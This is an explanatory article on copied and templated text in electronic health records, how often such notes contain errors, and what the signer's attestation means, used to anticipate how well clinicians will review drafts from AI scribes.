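# What copy-paste in electronic health records predicts about human review of AI drafts

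## What goes into a medical note, and what does signing it mean?

A medical note is a clinician's written account of one contact with a patient, such as a clinic visit, a ward round or a phone call. Most hospitals and practices now keep notes in an electronic health record, the database that also holds the patient's prescriptions, test results and letters. The most common kind is the progress note, which records how a patient already under care is doing and what should happen next. The clinician responsible for the contact signs the note, and from then on other people rely on it as a true account.

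Progress notes usually follow the same order. They start with the history, which is what the patient reports, and the examination, which is what the clinician saw, heard and felt. Next come results, such as blood tests and scans, and then the assessment and plan, which cover what the clinician thinks is going on and what to do about it. These parts come from different sources, which affects how each can be checked. A recording of the visit can confirm what the patient reported, but it helps little with what the clinician felt during the examination.

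Daniel Marsh, an invented patient, is 71 and has heart failure. In March his ankles were swollen, and he was taking furosemide, which clears fluid, and lisinopril, which lowers blood pressure and makes it easier for the heart to pump. In April he comes back with his daughter. The swelling has gone, but he feels dizzy when he stands up, and he stopped the lisinopril eight days ago because it made him cough. His doctor, Dr Lind, takes his blood pressure, listens to his heart and lungs and presses his ankles. A blood test shows that his potassium is slightly low. She thinks he has now lost too much fluid, so she halves the furosemide, replaces the lisinopril with losartan and orders another blood test in two weeks.

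Several other people will use her note. The next doctor needs to know about the cough before prescribing lisinopril or a similar drug. A pharmacist may look for the reason for the new dose, and Marsh may read the note himself. In the United States the note also supports the bill, and reviewers for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, can refuse a claim that lacks signed and dated documentation.

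The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to keep accurately written records that justify admission and continued stay, support the diagnosis, and describe the patient's progress and response to treatment (CMS, 2020). Hospitals must keep these records for at least five years and may release the originals only under federal or state law, a court order or a subpoena. If Marsh falls in May and sues, the April note may be the best surviving evidence of whether anyone asked about dizziness.

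### One visit, several ways of writing it

If Dr Lind types the note from scratch, she chooses every word and has to check her own memory and typing. The most likely mistake is an omission. For example, she might record that lisinopril was stopped but forget to mention the dizziness. Omissions were common well before software drafted notes. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025), a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, cites a study of home nursing in which about half of the patient problems that nurses and patients discussed never reached the record. Nurses left some of these out deliberately because they judged them too minor or outside their job, so the figure is not an error rate.

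Typing a note also helps the doctor think. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Medical Economics for *Take note* (2026) that while typing a note he would sometimes realise he had forgotten to ask the patient something. He suspects that reading over a draft is less active than writing one.

Copying saves most of the typing. Dr Lind can paste a paragraph from an old note into the new one (copy-paste), or open the whole March note as the start of today's and edit it (copy-forward). Dr Lind or a colleague wrote that text for an earlier visit, so she now has to check whether each sentence is still true. If she misses "takes lisinopril daily", the note contains a temporal error, which is a statement that was true when first written but is now out of date. A reader who did not know about the cough would have no reason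 to question it.

CMS's hospital rule lets a hospital rely on a history and examination up to 30 days old when it admits a patient, but only if someone examines the patient again and records any changes. The rule has no similar requirement for an ordinary progress note that starts as a copy of the previous day's note.

Templated text is text that the record system inserts automatically. One click might give Dr Lind a full normal examination: lungs clear, heart sounds normal, abdomen soft and not tender, no ankle swelling. Whoever built the template wrote those words without a particular patient in mind. Dr Lind never examined Marsh's abdomen, so leaving that finding in the note would be a commission error, a statement that contradicts what was done, said or found. To catch it, she has to notice one finding in a list of normal ones and remember that she didn't check it. Templates can also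 pull in laboratory results, so she doesn't have to retype the potassium, but she still has to check that the value is today's.

A doctor who dictates a note is again its author, and speech-recognition software only turns her speech into text. She has to check for transcription errors, and a small one can reverse the meaning. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which the software wrote "no vascular flow" when the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure.

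A human scribe sits in on the visit and writes the note as it happens. The scribe picks the words and decides what to leave out, so Dr Lind is checking someone else's account of a conversation she took part in. A doctor reviewing an AI draft is in a similar position, but a scribe in the room can see Marsh grip the chair as he stands, and can ask Dr Lind afterwards what she meant.

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Marsh agrees to the recording, and a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to generate new text) converts the conversation into a note under the usual headings. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs it, as described in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout. The model chooses the draft's wording and selects what counts as clinical.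 It leaves out small talk and can connect a symptom mentioned in the first minute with a related one mentioned in the sixth.

The software works only from sound. Unless Dr Lind says "no ankle swelling", that finding is not on the recording, and she has to add it herself. The software may also attribute the daughter's words to the patient, or the patient's to the doctor. It may also produce a hallucination, which is content in an AI draft that has no basis in the consultation or the record. For example, the draft may read "reports no chest pain" when nobody mentioned chest pain. The sentence is plausible because most such notes contain it, and the next doctor will assume that somebody asked.

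So when Dr Lind reviews an AI draft, she has to check whether each statement matches what happened, who said it, and what is missing, all at the same time. Unless she goes back to the transcript, she does this from memory. Missing items are probably the hardest to spot, since this "requires recall, not just recognition" (Medical Economics).

The names for these errors overlap. If the AI draft had invented the abdominal examination, the error would be both a hallucination, because of where it came from, and a commission error, because of what it contradicts. Topaz and colleagues point out that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations while others also count omissions and clinical inconsistencies, so a hallucination rate reported without a definition is hard to compare across studies.

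### What the signature attests

Signing finishes a note, however its text was produced. The federal rule requires the person responsible for the service to authenticate each entry, in practice by signing it. CMS's *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals* (2009), a set of instructions for hospital inspectors, required hospitals to make each author take a specific action to verify that the entry was accurate and that it was either the author's own or one for which the author was responsible.

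The "or" in the first of these can be read to mean that a signer need not have written any of the entry, as long as they take responsibility for it. On that reading, the signer makes the same claim of accuracy for a sentence whether it was typed, pasted or written by a scribe.

The 2009 guidelines also barred doctors from authenticating an entry that could not be reviewed, for instance because nobody had transcribed it yet, and barred hospitals from treating a failure to object within some period as approval. These rules protect a doctor's chance to read the entry but don't establish that the doctor read it. For paper order sets (preprinted lists of treatments that a doctor ticks and signs), the guidelines went slightly further and called for the prescriber to initial each change to the form, which left at least some evidence of attention. They waived those initials for a single integrated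 electronic document.

Medicare's payment rules describe the signature more loosely. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", which are quite different things. Dr Lind could sign a draft unread and truthfully accept an obligation for it, but she could hardly claim knowledge of it. Under the same fact sheet, a doctor who relies on a medical student's note must "review and verify" it, while a scribe's entry requires only the doctor's signature, not the scribe's. *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements*, from Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, likewise requires the treating clinician to sign and date anything a scribe completed.

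Responsibility for an error is fairly clear where a doctor's licence is concerned. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the agencies that license and discipline US physicians. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the FSMB says that physicians still have a duty to review records created with AI, and that they "will likely be accountable" if poor oversight leads to an inaccurate record and harm. The boards have power over the people who use the software but not over the software itself. Failure to maintain adequate records was already the basis of 6% of their disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

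According to Medical Economics, most AI scribe vendors' contracts also require the physician to sign off on all output, and they broadly disclaim the vendor's liability. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Health Service in England wrote to general practitioners (GPs) in June 2025 saying that liability for these tools rests with the individual user or the practice.

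Texas law requires practitioners to review some records created with AI, though the duty is narrower than some summaries suggest. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI "for diagnostic purposes" if they review all records created with it to the standards of the state's medical board. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. A tool that only writes up a conversation may not count as diagnostic, but one that drafts the assessment might.

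How a court would divide the blame remains unsettled. Topaz and colleagues call liability for AI scribe errors unresolved and note that the Royal Australian College of Surgeons has asked for new civil liability rules. This uncertainty is compatible with the FSMB's position, because a board can discipline Dr Lind for signing a false note while a court separately decides whether the hospital or the vendor owes Marsh anything.

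In daily practice, the signer is almost the only check on a signed note. Medical Economics found no technical mechanism at UCSF, where 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, to ensure that physicians read notes before signing them.

### A good note and a true one

Researchers who study notes measure two things that are easy to confuse. The first is quality, usually measured with the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). A rater reads the note and scores it from 1 to 5 on each item: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. The total ranges from 9 to 45.

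The list includes "accurate", but a rater who sees only the note has little to judge that by. Marsh's copied-forward note is orderly, clear and consistent with itself, so such a rater may well give it high marks for accuracy even though it lists a drug he no longer takes. Only about three of the nine items (up to date, accurate and thorough) depend on what really happened, and a rater without other evidence would have to guess at those. A plausible note that was entirely made up could score just as well on the rest.

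The second kind of study compares the note with a reference standard, which is independent evidence such as a recording of the visit or the medication record. This is slower, and no single standard covers a whole note. An audio recording would show that Marsh mentioned dizziness and that nobody asked about chest pain. Pharmacy records would show whether he collected the losartan. Checking the abdominal exam would require a camera or an observer in the room.

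The difference affects how to read even encouraging results. Topaz and colleagues cite randomized evidence that physicians were more than four times as likely to rate a note accurate when a human scribe had written it as when they had written it themselves. The ratings are some evidence that the notes were right, since those physicians had been at the visits, but they would also be high if the physicians had only skimmed the notes.

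### An older case of the same signature

When Dr Lind signs a note, she vouches for its text, even if it was copied forward from an earlier day or drafted by an AI program. Clinicians have been signing copied-forward notes for more than two decades, and reused text makes up a large part of many records. How well they have caught the errors in that text is some evidence of how far to trust their review of AI drafts.

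Many notes already depend on this safeguard. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 29% of the US physicians it surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes, up from 20% the previous April. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic, the largest US record system, belonged to health systems that had adopted such a tool or were installing one by June 2025. Even then, many clinicians in a health system may not have access. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* found that the share of studied clinicians with access ranged from 7% to 64% across five academic centres. In the UK, Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs used AI scribes, compared with 14% of 1,003 in the August 2025 survey behind *Ambient AI in primary care*. Either use has grown very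 fast or the two surveys reached different sorts of GP.

Human review of AI drafts could be better or worse than experience with copy-paste suggests. Copied text was usually true at some point, and the signer often wrote it. An AI draft describes today's visit and can contain statements that were never true of anyone. Reviewers might be warier of a program than of a colleague, or they might rely on it more, a tendency known as automation bias.

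Some clinicians expect AI scribes to fix the copy-paste problem. "It's going to help the doctors," said an intensive care nurse interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*. "Sometimes their notes have too much copy and paste." If the nurse is right, errors from copied text will become rarer as newly generated drafts replace it, but reviewers' habits will carry over.

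## How much of the record is copied or templated?

Roughly half of the text in American clinical notes repeats something already in the patient's record, and hospital doctors often type less than a fifth of a note themselves. Researchers get these figures by two methods, which can give very different percentages for the same note.

One way to measure copying is to compare a note with the patient's earlier notes and count the matching words. This works on any collection of notes, but a match doesn't show how the words got there. The other way is to use the record system's log. Epic's software classifies every character by its origin, so researchers can add up how much of a note the author typed, pasted or inserted with a template. But the log doesn't show whether any of the text was new.

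### Measuring the same two sentences

Suppose Dr Lind's March note on Daniel Marsh has only two sentences: "He sleeps on three pillows and can walk one block before stopping. Lungs clear, heart sounds normal, abdomen soft and not tender." In April she pastes the first sentence into a new note and changes "three" to "two". A template inserts the second sentence, as it did in March. The April note has 22 words.

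A researcher could start with the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Software aligns the two notes with as few edits as possible, then counts the matching words. Here the alignment needs one substitution, so 21 of the 22 words match and the note is 95% reused.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) used a stricter rule. A word counted as duplicated only if it was part of a run of ten consecutive words that had already appeared, in the same order, in an earlier note about the patient or earlier in the same note. In Dr Lind's note, no ten-word run that includes "two" has a match. The words "He sleeps on" also count as new, because every ten-word run that includes any of them also includes "two". That leaves 18 of 22 words, or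 82%, as duplicated.

The log shows that Dr Lind typed three characters, about 2% of the note. The rest is almost evenly split between copied and templated text. Estimates of how much she copied are 95%, 82% or 48%, depending on the method.

The log can also give the higher figure, because it counts today's potassium result as templated if a template brought it in, even though the number is new. But if Dr Lind retypes an old sentence from memory, the log counts it as typed, although every word matches.

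Alignment scores also depend on word order. In *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013) moved one word in a seven-word sentence, and the alignment score fell to 73% even though both versions contained the same words. They also tested whether ordinary medical phrasing could explain the overlap between notes. Pairs of notes about the same patient overlapped by 29% on average, while notes of the same type about two different patients overlapped by only 2.9%, even though all the patients had the same chronic disease. They had excluded note types built from templates, so they attributed most of the difference to copying.

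Automated measures of redundancy seem to track human judgement fairly well. *Evaluating Measures of Redundancy in Clinical Texts*, a University of Minnesota study, reported an 82% correlation between its best alignment method and experts' ratings of outpatient notes.

### What comparisons with earlier notes have found

Jesse Wrenn and colleagues at Columbia University used text alignment to compare notes from 100 hospital admissions in 2006. They found that 54% of the average progress note duplicated earlier documents, according to Health Imaging's report on their 2010 *JAMIA* paper. The figure was 78% for sign-out notes, which residents (doctors in specialty training) write for whoever covers the next shift. Repetition built up during a stay. The researchers treated the first note of each kind as entirely new, and by the last one only 27.7% of the average progress note and 7.3% of the average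 sign-out note was new.

Some older figures look much lower because they count notes instead of words. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* cites two studies of records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In one, reviewers read 1,891 notes and found copied text in about 20% of them. In the other, a program searched 167,076 progress notes for runs of at least 40 matching words and found them in 9%. That program would miss Dr Lind's April note even if all of it were copied, because the note has fewer than 40 words.

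In the largest study, Steinkamp and colleagues analysed every note about adult patients that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, wrote from 2015 to 2020. That came to 104 million notes on nearly two million patients, and 50.1% of the 33 billion words duplicated earlier text. Physicians' notes were 30% to 70% duplicate. Notes on single events, such as phone calls and operations, repeated less than progress notes did. Patients with more notes had a larger duplicated share, which levelled off near 60%. The program used to detect duplicates missed paraphrases, so the true share of repeated text is probably higher.

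Steinkamp and colleagues also found that the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact of the collection starting in January 2015. The program had hardly any earlier notes to compare with a note from that month, but at least five years of them for a note from 2020.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) shows a slower rise in repeated text across 46 specialties at Oregon Health & Science University. The researchers compared each note only with the patient's previous note by the same author, so a growing archive could not inflate the result in the same way. Across about 1.05 million notes, the median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. Median length rose from 401 to 642 words over the same years in a larger set of 2.7 million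 notes.

Multiplying those medians gives a rough estimate of how much of the added length was repeated and how much was new. Repeated text would have grown from about 190 to 380 words per note, and new text from about 210 to 265. Clinicians call this kind of growth "note bloat", meaning extra length from reused or inserted text that adds little new information.

*CARE* (2026), a paper on software that summarises medical records, reports a much lower figure. In 500 hospital admissions, 19.9% of sentences repeated something from earlier in the same admission. Two sentences counted as repeats if at least 80% of the distinct words in the pair appeared in both. Both of Dr Lind's sentences would count as repeats, so the rule is not especially strict. The lower figure may have more to do with the comparison ignoring everything in the record before each admission.

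### Typed, pasted or inserted

Three studies used logs from Epic. Michael Wang and colleagues at UCSF analysed 23,630 hospital notes from eight months of 2016, and Miller's *Copy, paste, repeat* reports their results. Rule and colleagues had log data for 644,917 of their outpatient notes. The newest study, *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026), analysed 60,127 progress notes from 2017 to 2022 in one medical intensive care unit at the same Oregon university. Its "typed" category includes dictation.

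| Notes | Typed | Copied | Templated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF hospital notes, 2016 | 18% | 46% | 36% | Wang, in Miller |
| Oregon outpatient notes, 2018 | 29.4% | 14.7% | 55.9% | Rule and colleagues |
| Oregon intensive care, residents | 16% | 50% | 34% | Grattan and colleagues |
| Oregon intensive care, attending physicians | 26% | 17% | 57% | Grattan and colleagues |

Copying seems to be mainly a hospital habit. A ward doctor must write a new progress note every day about a patient who may have changed little since the day before. In clinics, where weeks or months pass between visits, templates supply most of the text.

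The Oregon outpatient study also shows how much the two methods' results can differ on real notes. In 2018 the median note repeated 58.8% of its words from the previous one, but on average only 14.7% of a note's text was copied. Although the two figures come from sets of notes that only partly overlap, most of the repetition probably came from templates, and 58.8% would greatly overstate the rate of copy-paste.

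Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of intensive care residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the typed share fell from 18% to 9%. The median note grew by 21%, to about 11,100 characters.

The figures for attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for the patients, are harder to interpret. Grattan and colleagues give a copied share of 17% for the whole period but 5% for both 2017 and 2022, without explaining the gap. The shares of copied, templated and typed text add up to only 87% in 2017 and 82% in 2022, which suggests that the yearly figures are medians. If so, the typical attending note was only about 5% copied, and a minority of notes had a great deal of copied text.

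ACDIS's *Use of SmartTools and copy/paste increased 'note bloat' by 8%, study finds* describes an analysis by Epic's research arm of 1.7 billion outpatient notes. Between 2020 and 2023, the average note grew from 4,628 to 5,002 characters, while the time spent on it fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. That is more than 1,000 characters a minute, several times faster than most people can type.

When physicians shorten their notes, they mostly cut reused text. *I had not time to make it shorter* used Epic data from early 2021 on 130,079 physicians who saw outpatients. Among those whose notes got shorter, copied text fell by an average of 18.9% and templated text by 17.2%.

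Templates also supply much of the text in the written instructions patients take home. In *Patient Digital Engagement With After Visit Summary in Ambulatory Care*, they made up 55.1% of primary care physicians' instructions and 63.6% of surgical specialists'.

AI scribes may reduce copying, as the intensive care nurse hoped. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 emergency departments in one US health system and found copied content in 9.4% of notes written with an AI scribe and 18.3% of other notes. But clinicians chose when to use the software, and may have avoided it for complicated patients whose notes would have contained more copied text anyway. Both figures are shares of notes with any copied content, so they can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

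### Whose text is it?

Clinicians copy from each other almost as much as from themselves. Steinkamp and colleagues traced 54.1% of duplicated text to the same author, either in an earlier note or earlier in the same note, and 45.9% to someone else. They assumed that the most recent note with the same words was the source. If a colleague copies Dr Lind's paragraph and she then copies it back, her copy is counted as the colleague's text, even though she wrote it. Two doctors who use the same template can also look as though one copied from the other.

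Epic's log avoids some of this guesswork, but it too can attribute text to someone who passed it on instead of the person who first wrote it. Grattan and colleagues read 173 residents' notes from 2022, mainly to look for errors. Every note contained copied text, and 46% contained text by another author.

In 25% of the notes, some of the text in the examination section came from another author, and in a further 10% all of it did. A doctor can reasonably reuse a colleague's summary of a patient's history, but the examination is supposed to be the signer's own.

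Whether trainees copy more than senior doctors seems to depend on the setting. They clearly did in the Oregon intensive care unit, but Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, found a smaller difference at two University of Washington hospitals. They compared 4,938 progress notes with the previous day's note on the same patient and found a median similarity of 66%. Trainees' notes were more similar from day to day than attending physicians' notes, but even the attendings repeated more than half. Similarity was also higher when the same person had written both notes.

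At UCSF, Wang's team found little difference between medical students, residents and hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital care) working without trainees. In the Oregon clinics, trainees wrote notes that were 26.3% longer than other clinicians' but 7 percentage points less repetitive, after adjustment for factors such as the type of visit.

The division of labour probably explains much of this. In the Oregon intensive care unit, residents wrote the long daily notes, which had a median length of 10,690 characters, compared with 1,922 for attending notes. An attending who adds a short note has less reason to copy than one who has to write the full note alone, as the UCSF hospitalists did, so seniority by itself doesn't seem to protect against copying.

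### Do busy doctors copy more?

Evidence from Oregon suggests that residents' workload is only slightly related to how much of their notes is copied or templated. Grattan and colleagues estimated each resident's workload from the number of notes the resident wrote that day, scaled to that resident's own quietest and busiest days. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree and range from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

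Workload had a correlation of 0.07 with the copied share of a note, 0.23 with the templated share and −0.21 with the typed share. With this many notes even 0.07 is statistically significant, but it means that workload accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in how residents' notes rank for copying. Residents seem to have copied nearly as much on quiet days as on busy ones. But the number of notes is only a rough measure of workload, and Grattan and colleagues could not fully account for how ill or complicated the patients were.

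The researchers also report a correlation of 0.86 between workload and note length. This is surprisingly high, since one might expect residents who write more notes to keep each one shorter. The correlation would be easier to understand if "length" meant the total characters a resident wrote in a day, but the researchers describe it as the length of a note.

### Outside the United States

Most of these figures come from American teaching hospitals and may not hold elsewhere. *Impact of a Standardized Note Template on Note Length* (Kleinschmidt and Twedt, 2022) reports Epic's averages for February 2022 as 5,070 characters per note in the United States and 1,800 in other countries. Shorter notes may include less reused text, but the averages don't show what the notes contained.

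Recent studies from other countries rarely report a copied share comparable to the American figures. Tsimiklis, Howson and colleagues (2024), in *Copying in medical documentation*, studied ward-round notes for 128 patients at a hospital in South Australia. They used four measures of similarity to predict which notes contained copying errors. A run of more than 850 characters unchanged from the previous day's note predicted these errors reasonably well.

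A 2025 Korean study, *Analysis of nursing notes and mapping of nursing surveillance activities*, looked at nurses' notes on patients who had their gallbladders removed. Most of the notes consisted of similar statements, with little free text about the individual patient. Heavy reuse evidently occurs beyond American doctors' notes, but how common it is in other health systems is largely unknown.

### Repeated text can be correct and useful

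These percentages measure how much text is copied or templated, not how much is wrong. Marsh still has heart failure in April, and a doctor who opens only the latest note needs to see that. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that clinicians repeat text because the record requires a new document for each visit and each author. Copying keeps the important facts together in the newest document.

The average inpatient admission note at Penn Medicine had 798 words of new text, while the average phone note had only 42, so a reader would need to open about a dozen phone notes to find 500 new words. But a doctor with ten patients whose records were of median length would have about 85 single-spaced pages to read, much of it repetition.

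Doctors also have better reasons to repeat themselves with some patients than with others. In *Similarity Analysis of Clinical Notes for Revealing Writing Styles*, Murata, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 98,038 records from the obstetrics and gynaecology department of Kyoto University Hospital. Fertility patients had the most repetitive records, followed by patients in cancer follow-up or women's healthcare. The researchers suggest that fertility doctors want to see the whole course of treatment, while doctors in follow-up care look for small changes since the last visit. Copying an old paragraph and altering one number can show such a change well, provided somebody has checked the rest.

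Wang, who measured the copying at UCSF, told Miller that he did not oppose copying in itself and favoured "judicious copying". Payne and colleagues at the University of Washington asked a physician to judge the text carried over in 88 pairs of consecutive notes. The physician found a risk from copying in 23 pairs. Most of these risks were minimal, and none was major.

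## How often is copied or templated text wrong?

Most clinical notes contain at least one error, however the text was entered. Two American studies that checked notes against independent evidence found something wrong or missing in 86% and 90% of them. Reused text probably causes only some of these errors, mainly outdated statements and records of examinations that nobody performed. Doctors also leave a lot out of their notes, as they did when notes were on paper.

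Error rates depend heavily on the reference standard, since each one can check only part of a note.

### Checked against the rest of the chart

The most detailed count of errors in copied text comes from the Oregon intensive care unit, where copying supplied about half of residents' notes. Grattan and colleagues randomly selected 180 residents' notes from 2022 and dropped seven because the patient had left the unit that day. One reviewer read the other 173 with the copied text highlighted and the typed and templated text masked. The reviewer compared each copied statement, where possible, with laboratory results, imaging reports, signed orders, other specialists' recommendations and the medication administration record, which lists the drugs given to the patient. The comparison covered the 24 hours before the author last revised the note.

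The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 149 notes (86%) had at least one. Omissions made up 61% of the errors, commission errors 28% and temporal errors 11%. One plan left out ampicillin, an antibiotic ordered for every four hours. Another note listed quetiapine, an antipsychotic, as on hold while the patient was still receiving it. According to a third, the patient's oxygen measurement had improved and the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, but the measurement had since fallen and the patient was back on the drug.

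The reviewer read only copied text, so the study has no error rate for typed text and can't show that copying caused the errors in 86% of notes. Residents who typed every word might also have made three errors a note.

The omissions are especially hard to attribute to copying. A missing antibiotic is in neither the copied text nor the typed text, so it is unclear how to assign the omission to either. A resident might paste in yesterday's plan and fail to add a drug that a colleague started overnight, but a resident typing the plan from memory could forget the same drug. The masking may also have inflated the count, since the reviewer could have marked ampicillin as missing when the resident had typed it two lines further down. Grattan and colleagues don't describe any check for this.

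Notes with a larger copied share should contain more errors if copying is the main cause, but only temporal errors showed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.22. Temporal errors were also slightly more common later in a patient's stay, when there was more old text to copy. Omissions and commission errors had no significant correlation with the copied, templated or typed share, and longer notes didn't have more errors in total. With 173 notes, correlations weaker than about 0.15 would not have been statistically significant, so copying may still have had a small effect on omissions. Every note also contained some copied text, so there were no copy-free notes for comparison.

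On the other hand, the 11% may understate the share of errors that came from outdated text. One note said "No new imaging", a phrase copied forward from two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans or X-rays in the past day. Grattan and colleagues classed this as a commission error, but the phrase was presumably true when somebody first wrote it, which would make it a temporal error. If many of the other commission errors were also old sentences, outdated text could account for up to 39% of the errors.

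All 521 errors were in the assessment and plan or in the review of imaging. None was in the physical examination, even though 76% of the notes had copied text there. This is weak evidence that the copied examinations were accurate, because the rest of a chart rarely shows what a doctor saw or heard at the bedside.

Two decades earlier, reviewers read 1,891 notes from Veterans Affairs patients and found about one error per copied note, a third of the Oregon rate. They looked for copying mistakes, contradictions, misplaced inserts and signature problems. They would probably have found more errors if they had compared each statement with orders and results, as the Oregon reviewer did. The Veterans Affairs reviewers found the highest risk of error when a clinician copied a colleague's note and then changed it.

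Thielke, Hammond and Helbig, in *Copying and pasting of examinations within the electronic medical record*, searched the set of 167,076 Veterans Affairs notes for copied examinations, which they considered the riskiest kind of copying. About 3% of examinations were copied, but 25% of patients' charts contained at least one copied examination. The second figure is higher because a chart holds many examinations. If copying happened at random, a patient with ten recorded examinations would have about a one in four chance that at least one was copied. Their program detected copying, not errors, so some doctors who copied may have examined the patient, found nothing new and reused the wording.

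### Checked by someone in the room

Checking whether an examination took place requires someone to watch the visit. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues followed nine emergency medicine residents through 180 patient visits at two teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The residents knew someone was watching and recording them, but they believed the study was about how they spent their time.

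The researchers looked at the physical examination and the review of systems, two parts of the note that doctors often fill with ready-made text. The review of systems covers symptoms in each part of the body, such as the eyes, lungs and skin. Trained observers, mostly undergraduates, ticked off each step of the examination as it happened, and two physicians listened to the recordings for any symptom that the doctor or patient mentioned. If a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers assigned it in whichever way favoured the doctor.

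The typical note listed 14 systems as reviewed, but the recording supported only five. Overall, the recordings supported 38.5% of the systems doctors documented as reviewed. For the examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the 1,429 body systems with a checkable finding in the note. The doctors had little time to do more, since the median visit included 6.6 minutes of observed contact.

Much of the mismatch in the review of systems came from one stock phrase. In 55% of notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, and the researchers took this as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored the phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems doctors had listed individually. By subtraction, the phrase alone accounted for 657 systems, of which the recordings confirmed 48, or 7%. Some doctors may have meant only "nothing else came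 up", but a reader could easily think somebody had asked about every system.

Doctors were much more careful about the part of the body the patient had come about. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. One would expect this if doctors inserted a full normal examination and then corrected only the part they had paid attention to. Berdahl and colleagues couldn't test that explanation because they didn't know which text came from templates and which doctors had typed.

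Some of the unconfirmed examinations may have been real. The researchers used the final note, which a senior doctor had signed and could have edited after seeing the patient, but the observers had followed only the resident. The observers, who were students, could also have missed a quick look at someone's throat. But the true error rate could also be higher than the study found, because three of the original 12 residents withdrew their data when they learned the study's purpose, and their notes may have been worse than average.

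Having a human scribe made little difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of the body systems recorded as examined in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one. All the scribed visits were at one hospital and the study was too small to test the comparison properly, but there was no sign that a third person in the room stopped doctors from signing for examinations they hadn't done.

Payment rules probably encouraged these long lists. Medicare had tied payment to documentation since 1995, and Berdahl and colleagues urged insurers to stop rewarding lengthy reviews and examinations. By then, Medicare had announced that its documentation requirements for office visits would change in 2021, so notes written today may contain fewer unsupported body systems.

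### Checked against recordings

Doctors may behave better than usual when they know they are being observed. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, avoided this by using unannounced standardised patients, actors trained to play a particular case and pass as real patients. The actors secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 physicians, and the researchers compared each recording with the physician's note. The notes omitted 455 findings and included 181 that never took place, or about six errors per note. At least one error appeared in 90% of the notes.

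Physicians in this study left out information two and a half times as often as they added false information. A note is a summary, so a doctor can reasonably omit details that have no bearing on the patient's care. The 181 false findings, an average of 1.7 per note, are harder to excuse. In Oregon, the reviewer found 1.2 commission and temporal errors per note, but checked only copied text and could not check the examination.

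A different team, led by Michael Weiner, filmed 49 visits by real patients to 11 clinicians at Veterans Affairs clinics and compared the transcripts with the notes (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*). Nearly half of the notes included information that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. They thought templates probably contributed, since the clinics' record system can fill in an entire note from a template. But like Berdahl and colleagues, they didn't trace individual errors to their source.

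The same notes left out much of what patients said. Only 15 of the 49 covered every medical problem the patient raised, and 22 covered every psychological or social one. By comparison, 45 included the psychological or social issues the clinician raised. Templates might explain part of this, because a clinician filling in set headings may skip a topic that has no heading. Clinicians may also have forgotten the patient's issues or judged them less important than the patient did.

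The raters had the transcript when they scored these notes on seven of the nine PDQI-9 items, and accuracy still averaged 4.0 out of 5. A high average on this scale therefore does not rule out unsupported statements in nearly half of the notes.

### Checked by patients

Patients can check some things that nobody else can, such as whether they denied having chest pain. For *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed people at three American health systems that let patients read their notes online. Of 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake other than a spelling or typing error. About two in five of those considered the mistake somewhat or very serious.

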